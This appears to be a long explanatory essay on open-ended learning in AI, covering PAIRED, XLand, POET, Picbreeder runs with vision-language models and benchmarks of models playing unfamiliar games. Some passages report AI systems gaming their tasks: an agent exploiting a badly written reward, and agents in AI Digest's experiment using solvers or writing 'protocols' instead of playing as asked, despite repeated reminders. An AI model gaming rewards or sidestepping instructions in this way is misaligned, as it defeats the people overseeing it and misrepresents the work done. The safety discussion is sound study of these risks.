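The generator gains nothing from an impossible level (0 − 0 = 0) or from one that both players solve equally well. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.1, the generator gets 0.7. Quick solutions score more, so the generator does best with the easiest level that only the antagonist can solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the generator has to find a harder one.

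Dennis and colleagues trained agents on generated grids, then tested them on unfamiliar mazes designed by humans. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Agents trained with a generator that simply tried to make them fail solved the same mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. PAIRED's success rates are low, but unfamiliar mazes test generality better than the system's own levels do. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later improved PAIRED, partly by rewarding the generator and players for keeping their choices varied. The improved version matched rival methods that reuse helpful levels from earlier in training.

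### XLand and the value of a richer world

All of these experiments used one type of task at a time. DeepMind's XLand, the setting of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, varies the goals too. A task consists of a 3D world, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. Goals combine a few relations, such as being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it, with "and", "or" and "not". A goal such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one therefore requires no new programming. In hide and seek, the seeker earns a point at every moment when it sees the hider, and the hider earns one whenever the seeker cannot see it.

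DeepMind's system kept changing the tasks to suit a population of agents, and each generation of agents began by imitating the previous one. The final agent scored at least some points on every test task that people could solve, though that is a low bar. It could play Capture the Flag after 700,000 games of other kinds. DeepMind describes its behaviour as generally applicable, not optimal for any particular task. When given an unfamiliar goal, the agent often tried things until it recognized that it had succeeded. About 30 minutes of extra training on a new task could improve its score drastically, while training from scratch often failed completely.

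Drawing tasks evenly from the same enormous space worked clearly worse than adapting them to the agents, so variety alone does not explain the result. Frans was impressed enough to write in his workshop notes that "AGI is a game design problem", though he added that the approach seemed to require an awful lot of computation.

### A definition, and a much stronger claim

It is hard to say whether such a system is open-ended without a definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose one that depends on an observer. The system produces a sequence of things, which could be terrains, agents or theorems. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts item number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the error of that prediction. The system is novel if

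$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

This means that however much the observer has seen, something even harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

or in words, if seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later item easier to predict. An open-ended system has to be both novel and learnable.

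Suppose that after seeing 10 terrains, an observer predicts the 20th with an average error of 5 and the 30th with an average error of 8. The larger error for the later terrain fits novelty. If seeing 15 terrains instead of 10 lowers the error for the 20th to 3, that fits learnability. A television showing random static fails the novelty test because once the observer has learned what static is like, they have nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability test because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

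By this definition, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended for human experts. It kept finding moves that surprised them, and they could learn from its games. But AlphaGo had one fixed goal, winning at Go, so this definition is broader than Stanley's.

Hughes and colleagues then argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. A system that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks would have to make discoveries people had not made, which is close to true by definition. They argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot keep doing this, because an observer who has learned the data will eventually stop being surprised. Their claim that the system has to gather new evidence for itself is more debatable. They accept that some dataset might in principle be enough, but think nobody could efficiently collect it in advance, since people rarely record in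 full how their ideas developed.

Even if Hughes and colleagues are right, a system like POET would not necessarily lead to superhuman intelligence. POET counts as open-ended on their definition, at least for a while, but its agents can only walk. Togelius claims much less for open-ended learning in his book. Hughes and colleagues want to combine it with foundation models, which would be used to generate new problems and select the interesting ones.

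### When the problems run out

"At least for a while" is an important qualification. Wang and colleagues measured how long POET keeps making progress by counting the terrains that were new, suitably difficult and eventually solved. For the original version, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds because it could vary only a few kinds of obstacle.

Their enhanced version of POET draws the ground with a small neural network that can grow more complex, so in theory it can produce any landscape. To tell whether a landscape is really new, they compared how the agents rank on it with how they rank on other landscapes. Suppose three agents rank last, middle and first on flat ground, which POET records as (−0.5, 0, 0.5). On high stumps the order reverses to (0.5, 0, −0.5), because the agent that wastes energy on flat ground by lifting its leg is now the best. The distance between the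 two rankings is $\sqrt{1^2+0^2+1^2} \approx 1.4$, so the stumps count as a new kind of problem. A landscape that looks different from flat ground but leaves the order unchanged has a distance of 0.

With these changes, POET was still solving new terrains after 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly from about 30,000. Wang and colleagues expect it to run out of new terrains eventually, because a two-legged robot can physically cross only a limited range of obstacle courses. They attribute this limit to the walking environment and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". XLand's successor had 25 billion task variants, but according to Hughes and colleagues, its agent still began to run out of new abilities after about a month of training.

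Togelius's experiments suggest that progress can also stall because learners reach their limits long before the problems run out. PINSKY had over a thousand solvable *Zelda* levels that its agents never solved, and Bontrager and Togelius's designer could have made much harder levels if the player had been able to handle them. A richer world would not have helped these learners much, and both teams called for agents that generalize better. The XLand successor improved with more tasks and also with a larger network, so the supply of problems and the learner's capacity probably both matter.

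Hughes and colleagues suggest drawing problems from much larger sources, including the web and learned world models, which are neural networks that generate a simulated world in response to an agent's actions. These sources would postpone the first kind of stalling but would also make it much harder to know what the agents might learn to do.

### Whether anyone could foresee the results

Hughes and colleagues define novelty to mean that an observer's predictions keep failing, and they accept that this is a safety problem. An agent may learn the wrong goal, or exploit a badly written reward as the sword-swinging *Zelda* agent did. Such an agent is also harder to correct than an ordinary system, because it may have no well-defined objective to change.

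Learnability is supposed to make up for some of this. Hughes and colleagues quote Lisa Soros, who worked on PINSKY, as saying that an open-ended system should surprise us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". If its products become too complex for people to understand, it is no longer open-ended for them, even if it still produces new things. Togelius's imagined coral reef would fail this test if he meant that nobody could ever understand it. But biologists do work out how reefs function, so he may have meant only that it would take a long time. That delay would still be a problem if somebody had to decide quickly whether to switch the system off.

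In his book, Togelius responds to arguments that AI will bring catastrophe partly by saying that building agentic systems is a choice. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats dangerous agents as inevitable. But open-ended learning, as he describes it, is a method for training agents, so anyone who uses it has already chosen to build them. The designers decide what kind of world to build, and the training process determines many of the tasks and skills. POET is safe to leave running because its robot can only cross obstacle courses, but for the same reason it will eventually run out of things to learn.

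Hughes and colleagues warn that a broader system, free to explore all of mathematics, might also spend its time on obscure theorems that are new and learnable but that nobody has any reason to care about.

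## Whether current models can explore without a goal and play unseen games

It is hard to write a rule that separates important theorems from obscure ones. Hughes and colleagues would leave that judgment to foundation models, which have trained on an enormous record of what people find interesting. Picbreeder, a website Stanley helped create, offers a way to test this idea. People spent years there choosing pictures simply because they liked them.

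### Breeding pictures

The Picbreeder website ran from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network generated each picture, using the coordinates of each point and its distance from the centre to determine its colour. Users picked the pictures they liked from a small set, and the site made new ones by randomly changing the networks behind them. After a few rounds, a user could publish a picture, and anyone else could continue breeding from it.

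Nobody set a goal, and some recognizable pictures had unlikely ancestors. In one family line, a face led to an eye, the eye to a frog and the frog to a car. Someone who wanted a car would hardly have started with the face. When researchers later took finished Picbreeder images as targets and evolved networks towards them, the search failed, much as Stanley would have predicted. (The targets were not out of reach for every method, though. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, works well if the researcher fixes the network's structure beforehand.)

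For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues including Togelius replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which are foundation models that take images as well as text. In each session, a model either picked a picture from a sample of 100 in the shared archive or started with random networks. It then saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more parents for the next 15. After 20 generations it published one picture and gave it a title. The team had at first let the models choose when to publish, but the models published almost immediately. Fresh copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings influenced which pictures later sessions saw.

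Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the team did six runs per setting with different random seeds. For comparison they had 9,758 pictures published by people, with their full ancestry. They used four measures:

- Semantic recall is how well the archive covers 1,824 everyday objects. For each object, a separate network finds the picture that best matches the object's name, and the score combines these best matches.
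- Visual coverage is how much the pictures differ in appearance.
- Semantic coverage is how much they differ in content, judging by one-sentence captions that a model writes for them.
- Tree balance is how evenly the family tree branches. It is low if most pictures descend from a few favourites.

For both kinds of coverage, a program picks 100 pictures that are far apart and grows equal spheres around them until every picture is inside one. The score is the final radius of the spheres. For example, suppose four pictures lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the program picks two instead of 100. Starting from 0, it picks 0 and 10, and the spheres need a radius of 2 to cover the other two pictures. Adding a picture at 5 would raise the score to 5, but adding ten more copies of the picture at 1 would not change it.

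| Who chose the pictures | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Default model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The default model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to people on semantic recall, but on both coverage measures it was no better than random choice, given the margin of error. So it could make recognizable things, but not many different kinds of them. Random choice got the highest tree balance because random branching spreads out evenly, so a high tree balance does not by itself show skill.

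The archives often contained dozens of trivial variations on one picture, such as a fox-like or fishbone-like shape, because the model kept going back to the same pictures. This happened even when the team randomised every choice within a session and left the model to choose only the starting picture and the ratings. The model also bred a car from an abstract bird, by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so every step after the bird was already part of a car. This is a single example, but Earle and colleagues report that people generally took bigger leaps between publications than the model did.

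### Noise, memory and personalities

Replacing the model's choice with a random action a quarter of the time raised semantic coverage from 0.696 to 0.717 without lowering recall. More randomness made the pictures less sharp, and recall fell to 0.084 when three quarters of the choices were replaced.

More memory did not always increase visual coverage. A model that saw only the current pictures published many duplicates, and its coverage was 0.527. Also showing it one previous step, the default setting, raised coverage to 0.614. With ten previous steps, coverage fell to 0.512, and several archives filled with nearly photorealistic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that repeatedly rereading its own reasons makes a model increasingly likely to stick to them. Coverage mostly recovered when the model saw the whole session, but in that setting the team also asked it to explain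 how its picture was new, so the extra memory may not be the reason.

Another language model wrote the personalities, which were 1,000 short character traits, and each session got one at random. Using only ten did not help, because sessions with the same personality kept returning to the same kind of picture in the archive. A personality that favored "the dry red color of terracotta clay" led to a large set of nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000, the 100 pictures offered to a session rarely included the kind that suited its personality, so it probably had to start from one that suited a different personality.

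This brought visual coverage close to the human level and semantic coverage slightly above it, though by less than the margin of error. But 10–20% of the pictures in these archives were busy, mostly grey patterns that depicted nothing and hardly ever appeared in the other settings. The captioning model has to caption each one, and if it describes similar patterns very differently, semantic coverage goes up without any gain in content. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning the same pattern several times to check for this. Until someone does, the score of 0.734 is not good evidence that the model explored as well as people did.

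The variety of tastes in a crowd also gave people an advantage that has little to do with individual creativity. One prolific Picbreeder user, BurnedDirt, fixated on simple shapes and straight lines, while others preferred insects or faces. A single model given different instructions can only imitate such a crowd.

Much stronger models have come out since, and they may explore better. The study gives some reason for doubt, because Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused even more narrowly on perfecting its pictures. Two small, weaker Qwen models that the team ran on its own computers had the opposite problem and produced only noise.

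### Playing a game for the first time

Picbreeder has no score, so people can always argue about who did better. Games are easier to judge, and Togelius thinks current AI does very badly at new ones. In February 2026 he told researchers on the Google Groups mailing list *Computational Intelligence and Games* about "What can we learn about AGI from game AI?", a position paper he had written with Graham Todd, Sam Earle and Georgios Yannakakis.

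This is probably the paper that NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarizes. Togelius and his co-authors discuss three methods. Agents trained by reinforcement learning overfit. Planning programs are more general, but they need a fast, accurate simulator for trying out moves, which most video games lack. Language models have trained on text, but hardly at all on sequences of game situations and actions. When they succeed at a game, they usually rely on software written for that game. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, but according to AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* it needed custom software, made bizarre repetitive mistakes and took far longer than a person.

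The paper proposes testing whether a system can play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without previous training on them and with no more practice than a person needs. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper's authors as saying that researchers are "nowhere near solving" this and "not even seriously attempting" it. According to the article, a curiosity-driven agent may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while a person usually works out a new one in under ten hours. That gap is smaller than it sounds, since the agent takes only about four times as long and NYU Tandon puts the human standard higher, at "perhaps tens of hours". The larger problem is that the agent would have to start more or less from scratch on the next game.

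Togelius was blunter in an interview with *IEEE Spectrum* that March. He had updated an older game benchmark to test language models, and NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him on how they did: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." He was probably talking about *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which describes more than 100 simple video games to a model in text and measures how often the model wins and how many of its steps have any effect. The games come from a competition Togelius helped start a decade ago, in which programs had to play games their programmers had not seen.

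Other tests from this period gave less extreme results. *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025) tested language models on new games invented by another language model, against agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary language models such as GPT-4o won 7.5–9% of the time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won 31–36%. That is still poor, but they won about four times as often as ordinary models at games neither had been trained to play, which is better than "they absolutely suck" would suggest.

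In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closer to the test that Togelius proposes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions of 100 popular games from the App Store and Steam, while people tried them out and asked for fixes. Then 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes per game, with no second try. Seven models played the same games. The software paused the game every second so that the model could think, look at recent screenshots and update its notes.

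The researchers set the median human score on each game to 100, counted any score below 1 as 1, and took the geometric mean over all the games:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{100} s_i\right)^{1/100}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score on game $i$. The best model scored 8.5. Complete failures lower this average sharply. A model that scored 27 on 65 games and 1 on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of about 8.5, though its ordinary average would be 18. The real results were roughly similar. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games, reached 10–30% of the human level on most of the others, and beat the median person on a few easy ones.

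The models had to choose a second of actions in advance, which may have hurt them in fast games. But they did worst on games that needed memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves, which slow reactions would not explain well. The models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in December 2026.

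There was also some contrary evidence by then. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which Popular Science mentions, combines a game-playing agent with the Gemini language model and can play some 3D games it did not train on. This kind of progress did not persuade Togelius. In May 2026 he told Seufert that "we have barely made any progress" on general game playing, and that no agent could reliably win new *Super Mario Bros* levels without a simulator.

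### Coding as a game

A model can write a playable game from one prompt and then fail to play it. Togelius's explanation is that coding is itself a game, with unusually clear rules and quick feedback on whether the code works. Developers can therefore train a model on coding by letting it try things and rewarding whatever passes the tests. He told Seufert that it is "not clear how well coding skill really transfers", just as nobody sees people get better at chess by playing *Super Mario Bros*.

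Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on small games with unexplained rules, gave a similar diagnosis in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said that developers had trained current models extremely hard for coding, and that a model sometimes misidentifies an unfamiliar game as *Pac-Man* or Battleships and cannot correct the mistake.

There is some evidence of transfer, however. In *Lmgame Bench*, training a model on *Sokoban* and *Tetris* improved its results on various other tasks. The reasoning models' better results on invented games also suggest transfer, since much of their training was on mathematics and code, though they also spent more computation on each move. Correct reasoning does not always transfer to play. In *Lmgame Bench*, a model correctly explained that Mario should keep up speed to clear a pipe, then chose the wrong action.

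Coding skill may also help more directly, because an agent can write a program that plays a game well even if the agent itself plays badly. In *Game2Player* (2026), coding agents wrote programs for 43 games, and the programs then played in real time for up to ten minutes per task. In racing games the programs scored 100.0 for progress, compared with 18.2 for the best of four vision-language models playing directly. In rhythm games the scores were 80.0 and 33.1. These were the largest gaps, and the agents had no working program for 42 of the 287 tasks.

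Each of these programs can play only one game, like the hand-written drivers in Togelius's car-racing contest. But a coding agent did much of the thinking behind these programs, and it could write another for the next game. This approach could even pass his top-100 test if the agent learned each game from the screen in a few hours, as a person does, without looking at the source code or practising thousands of times.

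Agents seem to favor this solution. AI Digest (2026), which sets tasks for a group of AI agents and publishes what they do, asked its agents in June to beat the hardest game they could. It had to tell them to play the games themselves, because many had been using solvers. Even then, one agent wrote a library of gameplay "protocols" while an automatic system reminded it six times that it was not playing a game.

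Poor play probably also limits how well models can make games. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could build mostly playable but somewhat broken text versions of two complicated card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*. The text versions looked good at first, but an experienced player would notice more and more problems. An open-ended system that generates whole games would need something that plays well enough to catch these problems.

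### General ability without an open-ended loop

Foundation models challenge the view that AI needs open-ended learning to become general. They acquired a very wide range of skills by predicting text that people had already written, without anyone having to build them a series of increasingly difficult worlds. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. Togelius concedes that agents are in some senses superhuman at coding and maths, and he expects them to become much better at designing and running complex research within a year.

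None of this contradicts Togelius's book, which treats foundation models as a promising route of their own. It is more of a problem for the claim, in NYU Tandon's summary of the position paper, that an AI that cannot handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictable real world. If a system can prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, and still lose a casual phone game, then an AI can do new and difficult things elsewhere without succeeding at new games.

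People may learn new games quickly partly because games suit them. Togelius and his co-authors write that well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". This also makes games a strange test of intelligence in general, especially for Togelius, whose book describes human intelligence as one idiosyncratic set of abilities among many. Ying and colleagues avoid this problem by claiming to measure only "human-like" general intelligence.

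Models' improvement in coding and mathematics gives Togelius's view some support. A model attempts a problem, a program runs the code or checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The problem and the checker together are an environment in the usual reinforcement learning sense. If much of the recent progress came from training like this, he was right that good environments matter a great deal. The improvement also fits his view that models are strongest at the "games" they have practised.

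The success of checkable rewards does not show whether training environments have to be open-ended. Developers can make a lot of progress with a very large collection of problems that have right answers, which is closer to Procgen's 100,000 levels than to POET. They could also generate new problems as the model improves, which would be a real step towards open-ended learning. To find out whether that step matters, someone would have to train two similar models with the same amount of computation, one on a fixed collection and one on problems that keep changing.

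A checker also cannot show which problems are worth solving. Mathematicians had picked out the famous open problems long before AI solved them. The boring papers that Togelius gets from research agents loosely resemble the output of the default Picbreeder model, which made recognizable pictures but kept repeating them, though the Picbreeder models are now well behind the best. Togelius also says that such a paper would once have been a respectable first publication for a doctoral student, and many doctoral students go on to choose better problems.

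Togelius expects doctoral training to become more like art school, with less time on technical skill and more on developing taste in research questions. He advises new researchers to leave well-studied problems to others and work in areas that are still unexplored. This advice is about what people should do while agents handle more of the routine work, and he does not argue that agents could never learn to explore.
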